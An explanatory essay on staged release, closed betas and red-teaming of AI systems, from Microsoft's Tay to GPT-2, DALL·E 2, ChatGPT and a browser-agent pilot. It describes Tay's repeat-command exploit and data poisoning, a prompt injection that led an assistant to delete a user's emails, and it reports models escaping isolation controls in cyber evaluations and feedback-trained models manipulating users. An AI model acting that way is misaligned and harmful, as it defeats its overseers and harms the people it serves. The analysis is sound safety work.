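# Staged release and closed beta testing of AI systems, and whether red-teaming should simulate coordinated attacks

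## What happened to Tay, and what the terms mean

Staged release means opening a new AI system to successively larger groups of users, or releasing successively stronger versions of it, and deciding after each stage whether to continue. For example, a company might let a thousand people try an assistant, spend a month reviewing what went wrong, and then admit a hundred thousand. The first outside users often join through a closed beta, a trial open only to a limited group, such as people who were invited, before anyone can sign up. Other developers open a system to everyone on the first day, and some defend this by arguing that a small group will never find the problems a large one finds.

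Red-teaming, which can accompany either kind of launch, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find faults before real attackers do. For example, an employee might try to make a shop's chatbot insult customers. Some real attacks are coordinated, meaning that several people or accounts share findings, repeat one another's inputs or act together toward one aim. People disagree about whether red teams should simulate such attacks.

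Both questions became prominent in March 2016, when Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter, withdrew it within a day and blamed a coordinated attack. The facts do not fit very well with the obvious conclusion that Microsoft should have tested Tay first.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit unveiled Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016. It wrote like a teenage girl, and the company meant it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. People could also reach it through the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, but its replies on Twitter were public. Its selling point was that it got smarter the more people talked to it, as one of its developers told BuzzFeed on launch day, according to Walker (2016) in the magazine *Reason*.

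The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* puts sixteen hours between the first and the last. That is about a hundred tweets a minute, too many for a small staff to read before they went out. Within hours the account was praising Hitler and abusing feminists. Shortly after midnight Eastern time, it posted a message about needing sleep and went quiet. On Thursday morning Microsoft was deleting the worst of its tweets.

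Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. Its first statement, which The Verge reprinted, described a machine-learning project whose inappropriate responses reflected "the types of interactions some people are having with it", and did not mention an attack. On Thursday, a spokesperson wrote to eWeek blaming "a coordinated effort by some users" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). On Friday, the company blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

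Tay came back once, on 30 March. It posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then repeatedly sent the line "You are too fast, please take a rest" to more than 210,000 followers, according to The Guardian's *Microsoft’s racist chatbot returns with drug-smoking Twitter meltdown* (2016). Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, put the rate at several tweets a second. Microsoft made the account private and said someone had switched Tay on by accident during testing, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*. Tay was evidently still connected to its public account while Microsoft was repairing it.

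### An echo, or something learned

Tay's best-documented fault was that anyone who typed "repeat after me" could make it post whatever words came next. The Verge traced many of the nastiest tweets to this command. Walker called it poorly conceived programming that, once discovered, soon had users of anonymous message boards feeding Tay the most offensive lines they could think of. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes a post on one such board, 4chan, that urged others to flood the bot with abuse. This can fairly be called coordinated, in the loose sense that people shared a trick and encouraged one another to use it. Microsoft did not say how many accounts took part.

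Repeating a user's words does not change the system, however. For Twitter's users to have taught Tay to be racist, as the popular version of the story has it, Tay would have needed online learning, which means updating a system from its users' inputs or ratings while it is in use. A music service that changes tonight's suggestions because of what listeners skipped this afternoon is learning online. Attackers can exploit online learning through data poisoning, which means supplying inputs or ratings meant to make the system behave wrongly for others. If a hundred accounts mark rude replies as helpful until the chatbot is rude to everybody, they have poisoned it. The number of accounts needed depends on the system's design. An attack counts as poisoning only if it harms a third party, meaning that somebody who never typed anything offensive gets a worse answer because of what other people typed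 earlier.

Whether Tay's users managed this is much less certain than most retellings suggest. Tay wrote some of the offensive tweets without being told to repeat them. In an example from The Verge, a user asked, after an unremarkable exchange, whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". But over about fifteen hours Tay posted both that feminism was a "cancer" and that it loved feminism, which looks more like a program recombining scraps of text than one that had learned a view.

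The text Tay repeated may not have come from that day's users. In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Smerity argued that Microsoft had trained the bot on text that was already toxic, and that most of the replies that drew attention, including the witty ones, were nearly exact copies of older posts. One much-admired answer duplicated a reply someone had written a month before. If Smerity is right, Tay may have done no online learning at all.

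The best evidence on the other side comes from inside the company. Eric Horvitz, then managing director of Microsoft's research division, asked his senior language team to find out what had happened, and two years later he discussed the result with Vanian (2018) in *Unmasking A.I.’s Bias Problem*. Staff concluded that Tay's makers had overlooked basic good practice for chatbots and set no limits on the kind of data it would "absorb and build on". This implies that Tay did absorb data, but it is a journalist's paraphrase and doesn't establish how much Tay had absorbed by midnight on its only full day.

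Microsoft could have settled whether Tay's model had lastingly changed by publishing its logs or by asking the model the same questions before and after the launch, but it did neither. WBOI's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) noted that the company declined to say how it had written the algorithm, and Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, found that the apology did not explain the oversight either. The repeat command is established, but lasting change in the model is a plausible inference that nobody outside Microsoft has been able to check.

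Security specialists have mostly taken the inference as fact. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which lists the episode as "Tay Poisoning". According to the entry, whose text PromptRiskDB reproduces, the attackers exploited a feedback loop and skewed Tay's dataset toward abusive language by using the repeat command again and again, and Tay then produced such language unprompted "during interactions with innocent users". That harm to third parties would make the episode poisoning. MITRE classifies the case under a technique that its *Poison Training Data* defines as tampering with a model's training data or the labels on that data. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, still puts Tay first in its list of prominent real-world poisonings.

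ATLAS grew out of a threat matrix that MITRE and Microsoft released together in 2020, according to Law, of the University of South Australia. Microsoft's involvement gives the ATLAS entry on Tay somewhat more authority than a press report, though the entry adds no logs or measurements to what was public in 2016. "Poisoning" is a reasonable description of what Tay's attackers were trying to do and of what its advertised design left it open to, but Tay should not count as a measured case of users changing a model.

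### What Microsoft had tested

On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The post is short and remains the company's main public account.

Lee wrote that during development the team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering and conducted extensive user studies" with diverse groups of people. He said it had also stress-tested Tay under varied conditions to make talking to it "a positive experience". The team waited until it was comfortable with how Tay behaved with users before seeking a broader group, from which it expected to learn more. Twitter seemed the logical place to find a massive one. The attack came within 24 hours. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and he accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He also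 held that developers cannot predict every misuse and have to improve AI with many people, often in public.

Microsoft says it tested Tay on users before the launch, and by Lee's account it had also thought about abuse. Any useful criticism therefore has to be about the kind of testing, or what came after it, rather than whether Microsoft tested Tay at all.

Lee said little about how Tay was tested. He did not say how many people took part in the studies, how long they lasted, whether anyone asked the participants to misbehave, or whether Tay was learning from them at the time. The stated aim still suggests a weakness in the studies. A study of whether ordinary people enjoy talking to a chatbot will recruit people who are willing to enjoy it, and their pleasant conversations are a poor guide to what a bored and hostile stranger will type. Smerity called the repeat command a trivial way in.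 If so, one hostile tester could have found it in a few minutes without a simulated coordinated attack, and what the crowd added was volume and an audience.

Horvitz's later account is hard to reconcile with Lee's claim that the company had prepared for many types of abuse. Horvitz told Vanian in 2018 that it had not planned for how Tay would behave "in the open world". The two may be talking about different things. New America notes that Tay had canned replies for some sensitive topics, which is a form of filtering, while Horvitz's staff found that Tay lacked a limit on the data going in. Where the accounts conflict, Horvitz's probably deserves more weight, because he was looking back on an internal review, while Lee was writing two days after a public embarrassment.

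The post describes no stage between Microsoft's user studies with recruited groups and Tay's release to anyone with a Twitter account.

Microsoft did have one reason to think this was safe, because a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which it had launched in China in May 2014, had some 40 million users by the time of Tay. Lee wrote that this success had led the company to wonder whether such a bot would be as captivating in "a radically different cultural environment", and that Tay was the first attempt to find out. XiaoIce was in effect a trial of the idea that lasted nearly two years and was far larger than any closed beta, but it did not show Microsoft what would happen in the United States in an afternoon. The comparison cannot show why, because the two bots differed in language, audience and platform, and Microsoft has not said how far they shared code or filters. It does suggest that a trial's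 size is a poor guide to its value when the participants are unlike the later users.

### Why an ordinary beta test might not have helped

*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, by the computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), argues that the usual way of testing software with the public does not carry over to software that learns, meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. This is a broader criticism than saying that Microsoft tested the wrong things.

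Ordinary software stays the same after release until its developers change it. When beta testers report an error, someone on the team understands the code well enough to find the cause and send out a fix. A learning system keeps changing after testing, so the version in use is no longer quite the one the testers approved. If it runs on a neural network, the developers may also be unable to trace a bad reply to a particular cause. Miller and colleagues concluded that such software always has the sort of weakness Lee described. Tay's developers might not have foreseen this particular attack, but they should have expected problems they couldn't predict.

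They proposed a more gradual release. The developer would first run a controlled experiment with volunteers who had opted in, regulating what people could say to the bot and recording how it changed. A body like the review boards that approve university research on human subjects would examine the plan. A limited release would follow, with a plain warning to users and the public that the software may change unpredictably. They also wanted people to monitor the output, above all in the first 24 hours. Had Microsoft done that, they argued, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets, and the attackers, unable to tell whether they were having any effect, would have lost their audience.

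The monitoring proposal is sound, but at a hundred tweets a minute and ten seconds to read each one, Microsoft would have needed about seventeen people reading at all times. It could have afforded them, or it could have let in fewer users so that there were fewer tweets to read.

A larger problem is that the argument assumes Tay learned. If the repeat command caused most of the damage, the fault lay in a feature that did not change with use, and a conventional beta test with a few mischievous participants would have been enough to find it. The critique is more convincing as a warning about learning systems in general than as an explanation of what happened to Tay.

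### What changed with Zo

Microsoft released its next English-language chatbot, Zo, in December 2016. In *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Go With Zo*, Hernandez (2016) noted that the company was being more cautious. Zo began on Kik rather than Twitter, by invitation only, and people who wanted access had to provide their Kik username and Twitter handle, according to a *Wired UK* report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*. This was a closed beta, and Microsoft knew something about the people it let in. Microsoft (2016) said in its 13 December announcement that it planned to bring Zo to Skype and Facebook Messenger later.

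Microsoft wrote that Zo still learned from its conversations but had "strong checks and balances in place to protect her from exploitation", which the company did not describe. One restriction visible to users was Zo's refusal to talk about politics, which VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Zo chatbot refuses to talk politics* reported. Wikipedia's *Zo (bot)* quotes a critic in *Quartz* who found the bot "politically correct to the worst possible extreme" and quick to scold anyone who touched on a forbidden subject.

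Horvitz told Vanian in 2018 that Microsoft now rolled its bots out slowly and watched how they behaved as the audience grew. Faults still reached users. In its early months, Zo called Windows "spyware" and the Koran "very violent", and staff had to adjust it after each incident. Microsoft kept Zo running after both incidents and closed it in 2019, one platform at a time.

We can't tell from Zo's record whether the invitations helped, because Microsoft changed the venue, the permitted subjects and the monitoring at the same time as it limited the first audience. A bot that will not discuss politics, in a private chat where no crowd is watching, gives attackers little to gain, even if many people can use it.

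## The case for starting with a small, monitored group

Inviting a few people first, as Microsoft did with Zo, has since become common, and some companies have explained why they do it. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI staff wrote that starting with few users let them learn "about safety and policy issues at small scale" and apply the lessons before a larger launch, and that real use had taught them far more about misuse than research alone could have. OpenAI (2020) said it opened its first commercial language model to a limited group partly because it could not "anticipate all of the possible consequences of this technology". Anthropic gave a similar reason in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced a trial of an assistant that works inside a web browser: "Internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse".

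The strongest version of this case is that nobody can predict how people will use a new system, so some people have to use it before its faults are known. The developer should therefore start with a few users whose identities it knows, monitor what happens, and remain able to withdraw the system. This argues against relying on laboratory tests as much as against releasing to everyone at once. The argument rests on four claims, some much stronger than others.

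### Fewer users, less harm

If every user has the same small chance of getting a dangerous answer, a thousand users will get a thousandth as many as a million users. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that the first users of OpenAI's image generator made over 3 million images in about a month. OpenAI flagged less than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. Even if users had shared every image, there would have been at most about 450 confirmed violations. Four months later, users were making 2 million images a day, and at the same rates the maximum would be about 300 confirmed violations a day.

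Starting with a small group limits harm when harm happens one user at a time. With Tay, one person's mischief reached anyone reading Twitter, so the size of the audience was what mattered. Software that acts by itself can do damage even with no customers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that models in its internal cybersecurity evaluations had got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

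Partly for this reason, developers now set conditions on steps that come before external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate precautions for research, internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff before any outsider has the model) and external deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that a developer should have to document a model's safety before continuing certain kinds of advanced training.

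Starting with a small user group also stops limiting access once the model leaks. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Changing course while it is cheap

David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* is a well-known source for the idea that early faults are easier to fix. Technology Liberation Front (2018) quotes its central line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes much of this difficulty to groups that have formed around the technology and want it to continue.

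A small trial is meant to reveal problems early, while few people would be disappointed by a change. Suppose an assistant that books travel turns out to be easy to trick into buying the wrong ticket. With a thousand testers, the company can remove the feature in an afternoon and apologise. If thousands of travel agents have reorganised their work around it, they will object to losing it, and the company will be tempted to release a patch without knowing whether it fixes the problem.

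This is a good argument for services that run on the developer's own computers. OpenAI used it in 2020 to explain why it was selling access to its GPT-3 models rather than publishing them, saying that "access cannot be adjusted" if a published model turns out to have harmful uses. For anything people can download, release to a few people is about as permanent as release to everyone. The argument is also weaker for the social consequences of a technology, which interested Collingridge most. A test with a thousand users can expose a bad booking feature, but it can't show what happens to employment or to trust in the news when everybody has the system.

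### Reading what happens

If each tester sends twenty messages a day and a reviewer needs ten seconds to read each message, seven full-time reviewers could read everything a thousand testers write. For a million users, the company would need about seven thousand reviewers.

Developers who monitor use closely find things they did not expect. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation and malicious code, and then found people using GPT-3 to write spam about dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of its models' output because it feared long misleading articles, but a pilot with a small number of customers showed that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

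The pilot is good evidence for starting small. The other discoveries are weaker evidence, because OpenAI made them over nearly two years while access was growing, and they may support monitoring at any size. A small trial also doesn't guarantee that somebody reads everything. With DALL·E 2, human reviewers confirmed fewer than a third of the flags, and Jang gave no estimate of the violations that nobody flagged. To benefit from a trial small enough to read in full, a developer has to read all of it, or at least a random sample of what its filters let through.

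### Systems that learn have to meet their users

An ordinary language model's parameters are set in training and don't change while people use it. The model computes each reply from those parameters and the conversation so far. A bad reply goes to one person and doesn't affect the replies other people get.

Online learning removes that protection. Leaving out random noise, the update rule in ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* is

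θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, zₜ)

where θₜ stands for the parameters at time t, zₜ for the latest input or rating, and F for the method of updating. A bad input enters θₜ₊₁, which the system then uses for everyone, so the fault spreads. The system computes θₜ₊₂ from θₜ₊₁, and so on, so the fault also lasts.

For example, imagine a chatbot with a rudeness setting from 0 to 10 that moves 1% of the way towards each rating it receives. It starts at 0. After a hundred ratings of 10 from pranksters, the setting is about 6.3. A hundred honest ratings of 0 then bring it down only to 2.3, so the chatbot is still ruder than it was at the start, even to people who never rated anything. Language models are much more complicated, but *LLM Hypnosis* demonstrated a similar weakness in models trained on feedback. One user could cause lasting changes for everyone using only prompts and votes.

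A developer therefore can't test such a system properly without users, because part of what it is testing exists only once people use the system. The choice of users matters too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training a model to win approval gives it an incentive to manipulate the people most open to manipulation. A trial among the company's engineers could miss this behavior.

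This is the best of the four arguments because it follows from how the system works and doesn't depend on guessing what people will do. It also implies more than its supporters usually admit. If users shape the system, each larger group will shape it again, which makes every expansion a new trial. A successful trial with a thousand people is therefore weaker evidence about the version that a million people will produce.

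Developers can make this manageable by regularly saving copies of the system, so that staff can return to an earlier version (a rollback), and by delaying updates. They collect a day's ratings, remove suspicious ones, train a candidate version and test it before putting it into service. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* likewise advises builders to choose what enters each update, measure what gets worse and keep enough of the earlier state to recover. Between updates, people use a fixed, approved version, which largely answers Miller and colleagues' objection that a learning program soon stops being the one its testers saw.

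Both precautions have drawbacks. A system that updates overnight can't use what users told it that morning, and a rollback discards what honest users taught it along with the attackers' changes. If the attackers worked slowly, the saved copies may contain those changes too. Real environments also can't easily be reset, a limit that Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) ran into in *CLaaS* when designing a system for agents that learn from experience. A developer can restore an earlier version of the model but can't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

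### How to build a stage

Anthropic's browser trial illustrates most of the case for starting small. In August 2025, the company offered 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan an extension that let Claude click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger was prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email and the assistant obeys them. In one test, Claude obeyed a fake security notice and deleted a user's emails without asking.

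Anthropic wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and who had no safety-critical or sensitive systems. This limits the harm if something goes wrong, but careful volunteers are also less likely to run into problems. A developer that chooses its own testers may also favour friendly ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

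The developer then needs logs that record each input, reply and action, along with the account, the time and the exact version of the system. Staff need the version to know which copy to restore, and the account for account-level monitoring, which means looking for misuse across an account's conversations or across linked accounts. For example, an odd sentence typed by ten people looks harmless to a reviewer who sees it only once.

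Before the stage begins, the developer should also write down an exit criterion, the condition the system must meet before more people get access. In Anthropic's tests of 123 attack cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them, and the company said it wanted these figures "much closer to zero" before wider release. Later that year, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan. By then, it had a newer model and improved safeguards, and 1.4% of attacks succeeded against them in a different test, which gave an automated attacker a hundred tries in each setting. In the same test, about 11% of attacks succeeded against an older model with the launch version's safeguards.

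The stage worked roughly as intended. Anthropic found a fault, held back, improved the defences and then let more people in. But "much closer to zero" set no specific threshold, so Anthropic could have declared success at 4%. The figures also came from its own attack tests, which needed no outside users. The company did not say in either announcement how many real attacks its thousand testers had encountered, so it is hard to know what the pilot added to the laboratory work.

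Someone also has to be able to stop the trial without first persuading the people whose deadline depends on it. Tay was tweeting so fast that an hour spent finding the right manager would have let it do much more damage. Finally, the staff should rehearse a rollback and test the restored system away from the public. Microsoft evidently failed to keep its testing private when Tay came back online by accident.

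### An example: a chatbot with memory

A city library might run a chatbot that remembers things between conversations. Some of its memory is private, such as a particular reader's liking for crime novels. Some is shared. When readers correct the chatbot about opening hours or fines, it saves the correction and uses it in answers to everybody. A false shared entry therefore spoils answers for every reader, rather than just one as a false private entry would. This is also the main danger of online learning, and shared memory has it even if the model's parameters never change.

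The library admits 500 card-holders for six weeks, including twenty it has asked to cause trouble. The software logs each proposed shared entry with the account, the time and the conversation it came from. Each evening, the software saves a copy of the shared memory, and a librarian reads the day's proposals before adding any. If each reader proposes two entries a week, the librarian has about 140 to read each day, which takes twenty-five minutes. The exit criterion is two consecutive weeks in which no false entry stays in the shared memory for more than a day. The librarian on duty can switch the shared memory off without asking anyone.

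On the ninth day, users of three accounts tell the chatbot that the library has abolished fines, and the tired librarian lets it through. On the twelfth day, a reader complains at the desk, so the librarian switches off the shared memory and restores the copy from the ninth evening. The log shows that forty people received the false answer, and the library writes to them. Staff reread the honest entries from the past three days and restore them, leaving out everything from the three accounts. The false entry lasted longer than a day, so the two-week count starts again, and from then on any entry about money needs a second person's approval.

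The repair takes about an hour, but it doesn't help a reader who has already thrown away a bill. With half a million readers, the false answer might have reached 40,000 people, and the library would need about fifty full-time staff to read the proposals. It would have to use filters for most of that work, and the trial is its chance to find out which entries they handle badly.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

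The first deliberate test of staged release for a language model was GPT-2, an OpenAI program that continued whatever text a user typed. It had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of writing from the internet. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that the largest version could stay coherent for a page or more, and that it would not release this version because it feared people would use it for misleading news, impersonation, abuse and spam. It published a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It did not describe a plan to release the family of models in stages until May.

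| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report, and a model legal agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, and an updated report |

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and to use findings from smaller models when deciding on larger ones. They also hoped the delay would give the public time to become more sceptical of what it read.

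Between releases, OpenAI studied how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, who else was close to building such a model, and how people were using the versions already released. Staff watched public forums with a history of organising disinformation and abuse. They found discussion of misusing GPT-2, but it had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. They found no clear sign of anyone sharing malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they could not observe skilled groups such as state agencies this way, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

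OpenAI also shared the unreleased models with four universities or institutes. Its standard agreement required partners to report every four weeks and to submit papers for a safety review thirty days before sending them to a publisher. Partners could not publish without OpenAI's approval, which it could withhold only on safety grounds.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran a study at Cornell University to test whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They had three sizes of the model continue the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, then asked 200 people per size to rate the credibility of one story each from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two larger models could have been due to chance. Some respondents suspected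 fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre fine-tuned GPT-2 on far-right, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models quickly picked up the vocabulary and arguments of their sources, but they sometimes lapsed, as when one far-right text attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to Islam. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of the generated text, although it rarely mistook human writing for machine-generated text. Solaiman and colleagues reported that the University of Oregon was still studying GPT-2's biases and that the University of Texas at Austin was still studying how detectable the model's text was after fine-tuning.

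OpenAI's detector identified text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or more. Such high accuracy matters when machine-written text is rare. If one article in a hundred comes from a machine and the detector is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, about five of every six articles it flags will have been written by people.

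OpenAI still released the largest model in November. It said that the model's output seemed only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that publication would help people study how to detect generated text. Solaiman and colleagues added that people had built useful tools with the smaller models, such as writing aids, and that determined outsiders could replicate GPT-2 anyway. OpenAI also wanted to give other developers an example of a completed staged release.

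These are reasonable grounds for releasing a fairly weak model, but they aren't an exit criterion. In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774 million model could change its plan, but it didn't specify which findings or how much misuse. Middlebury then showed that extremists could adapt the model, and detection stayed below the level OpenAI thought necessary, but the plan did not change. The Cornell result also depends on which model is used as the baseline. The largest model gained 0.19 points over the 774 million model but 0.84 over the 355 million model. A developer that compares each version only with the last one it published can reach almost any level in steps that look small.

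The staged release of GPT-2 also tested very little of the case for starting with a small, monitored group. Anyone could download each released model, so OpenAI could not limit the number of users, read what they wrote or take the model back. GPT-2 also did not learn from use. The nine-month release did produce evidence that OpenAI lacked in February 2019, but it is impossible to say whether staging the release prevented any harm.

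### From stronger models to more users

With GPT-3, OpenAI staged access to the model instead of the release of the model itself. From June 2020, people could send text to the model over the internet and receive its reply, while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. Developers applied for access, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on the model before it went live, asking how open-ended it was and who would use it. OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021, citing progress with its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Tens of thousands of developers were using its models by then.

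DALL·E 2 went through the same stages faster. OpenAI began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in the spring of 2022, and in May started adding up to 1,000 people a week. It asked early users not to share realistic faces. They also flagged biased and sensitive images, and OpenAI used their reports in developing a fix that made pictures of people more diverse. In July, the company began inviting a million people (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). By September, DALL·E had more than 1.5 million users (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022).

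OpenAI expanded access in very uneven steps. If it kept to 1,000 people a week until July, only about ten thousand had access when it began sending the million invitations. A hundredfold jump over a few weeks leaves little time to learn from each increase, though OpenAI could still have closed the service at any point, which it could not do with GPT-2.

Toby Shevlane named this arrangement in *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, the developer lets people use an AI system but restricts what they can do with it, and prevents them from getting round the restrictions by modifying the system or taking it apart. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane contrasted this with open-sourcing, where anyone can download a copy. On this view, the release of GPT-2 was only selective disclosure, because OpenAI chose which versions to publish and then gave up control of them. Structured access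 makes monitoring and rollback possible, so most of the case for small trials depends on it. It also centralises power in the developer, an objection Shevlane took seriously.

### The comparison with drug trials

People often defend staged release by comparing it to a drug trial, which has similar phases. A new drug typically goes to a few dozen people to find a safe dose, then to perhaps a few hundred patients, and then to hundreds or thousands in a comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell it. In both cases, the number of people exposed grows only as the evidence improves, and the first participants know they are in a trial.

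But a drug stays the same from one phase to the next. Anthropic sensibly used a newer model and different safeguards when it widened its browser trial, while a drug company that changed the molecule halfway would normally have to repeat earlier phases. Some users of an AI system also try to make it harm other people, which patients don't do with a drug, and those people may never have agreed to take part in the trial.

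Drug trials are also better at showing cause and effect, because researchers assign patients to treatments at random. When violations fall during a staged release, the cause might be a better filter or new users who break the rules less often. A developer with a waiting list could easily find out by giving the new filter to a randomly chosen half of the people it admits. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported doing this in the trials described here.

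## The case for releasing widely and early

Some developers argue for releasing AI widely because certain faults appear only when many real users try a system. Similarly, even a well-run drug trial can miss a rare side effect that doctors notice only after millions of people have taken the drug. Other people favour wide release because they expect competitors to build the same thing soon, or because they object to one company deciding who gets a useful tool. These arguments are independent, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

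### Finding faults in public

Peter Lee made the first argument in his apology for Tay, writing that developers have to improve AI with many people and often in public. A small trial can easily miss a rare fault that wide use would expose. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A trial in which a thousand people hold ten conversations each has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a service with ten million conversations a day would encounter it about ten times daily. A larger public also includes people unlike the testers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that systems developed with fewer perspectives are more likely to work badly for some groups.

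OpenAI applied this reasoning on 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that ChatGPT gave plausible but wrong answers, changed its answer when a user rephrased the question, and sometimes followed harmful instructions. The company hoped users would report "issues that we are not already aware of", and offered up to $500 in credits through a feedback contest. It was particularly interested in harmful answers that came up in ordinary use. A red team is badly placed to find those because its members are deliberately attacking the system.

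OpenAI described the launch of ChatGPT as the latest step in its iterative deployment, which means releasing in steps and using what it learns from each one to improve the system and its safeguards. Experience with GPT-3 and with Codex, a model that writes computer code, had informed the safeguards. But the earlier steps had involved other models, and OpenAI mentioned no closed beta of ChatGPT itself in the announcement.

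The argument is sound for rare faults and unfamiliar users. A small trial is still worth running first, because it doesn't take a million people to discover a command like Tay's "repeat after me". Finding faults in public also means the public suffers from them first. With ChatGPT this was tolerable largely because the model stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled. The company could change the filter, replace the model or close the site, and it planned regular updates. But it could not take back an answer. If a criminal has already saved a working attack on a hospital's software, closing the site doesn't help the hospital. Wide release of a hosted model therefore makes sense when the harm from the worst single answer would be bearable, because reacting quickly helps much less when it wouldn't be.

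*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up even this control. Outside researchers learn more, because some safety research requires the weights, but the developer learns less because it can't see what people do with their copies. The argument for learning from users therefore applies mostly to hosted services.

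### Can others build it anyway?

The second argument is that withholding a model protects people only until somebody else has an equivalent. An early test came in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2 for nine months. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish one but changed his mind after talking with researchers, according to Solaiman and colleagues.

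Then two master's students at Brown University published their own replica of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of GROVER, an existing model, to GPT-2's training task. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, and used them as training text. On most datasets, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2. They valued the computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000.

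The students also argued that publication would help defenders, because large language models were the best available tools for recognising text written by such models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI gave the possibility of replication as one reason for releasing the full model that November.

But the people who could replicate GPT-2 were mostly not the people who would have used it for spam. In June 2019, a spammer who wanted the full model needed time and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but by September could download it. OpenAI's delay therefore held back people with little money or skill for about six months, and probably held back a government for less. Leahy's decision also suggests that replication doesn't automatically lead to publication, though a single group that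 chooses to publish can end the delay.

Two students could not rebuild a leading model today, but well-funded companies publish the weights of models that are only months behind. Several groups have tried to measure this lag. For each date, the research organisation Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch AI's newer work, listed in its *Open-weight models*, includes an estimate of the lag in hacking ability alone, which AISI also measured. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them with private test data.

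| Source | Ability measured | Models or period | Lag of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
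| AISI | Hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
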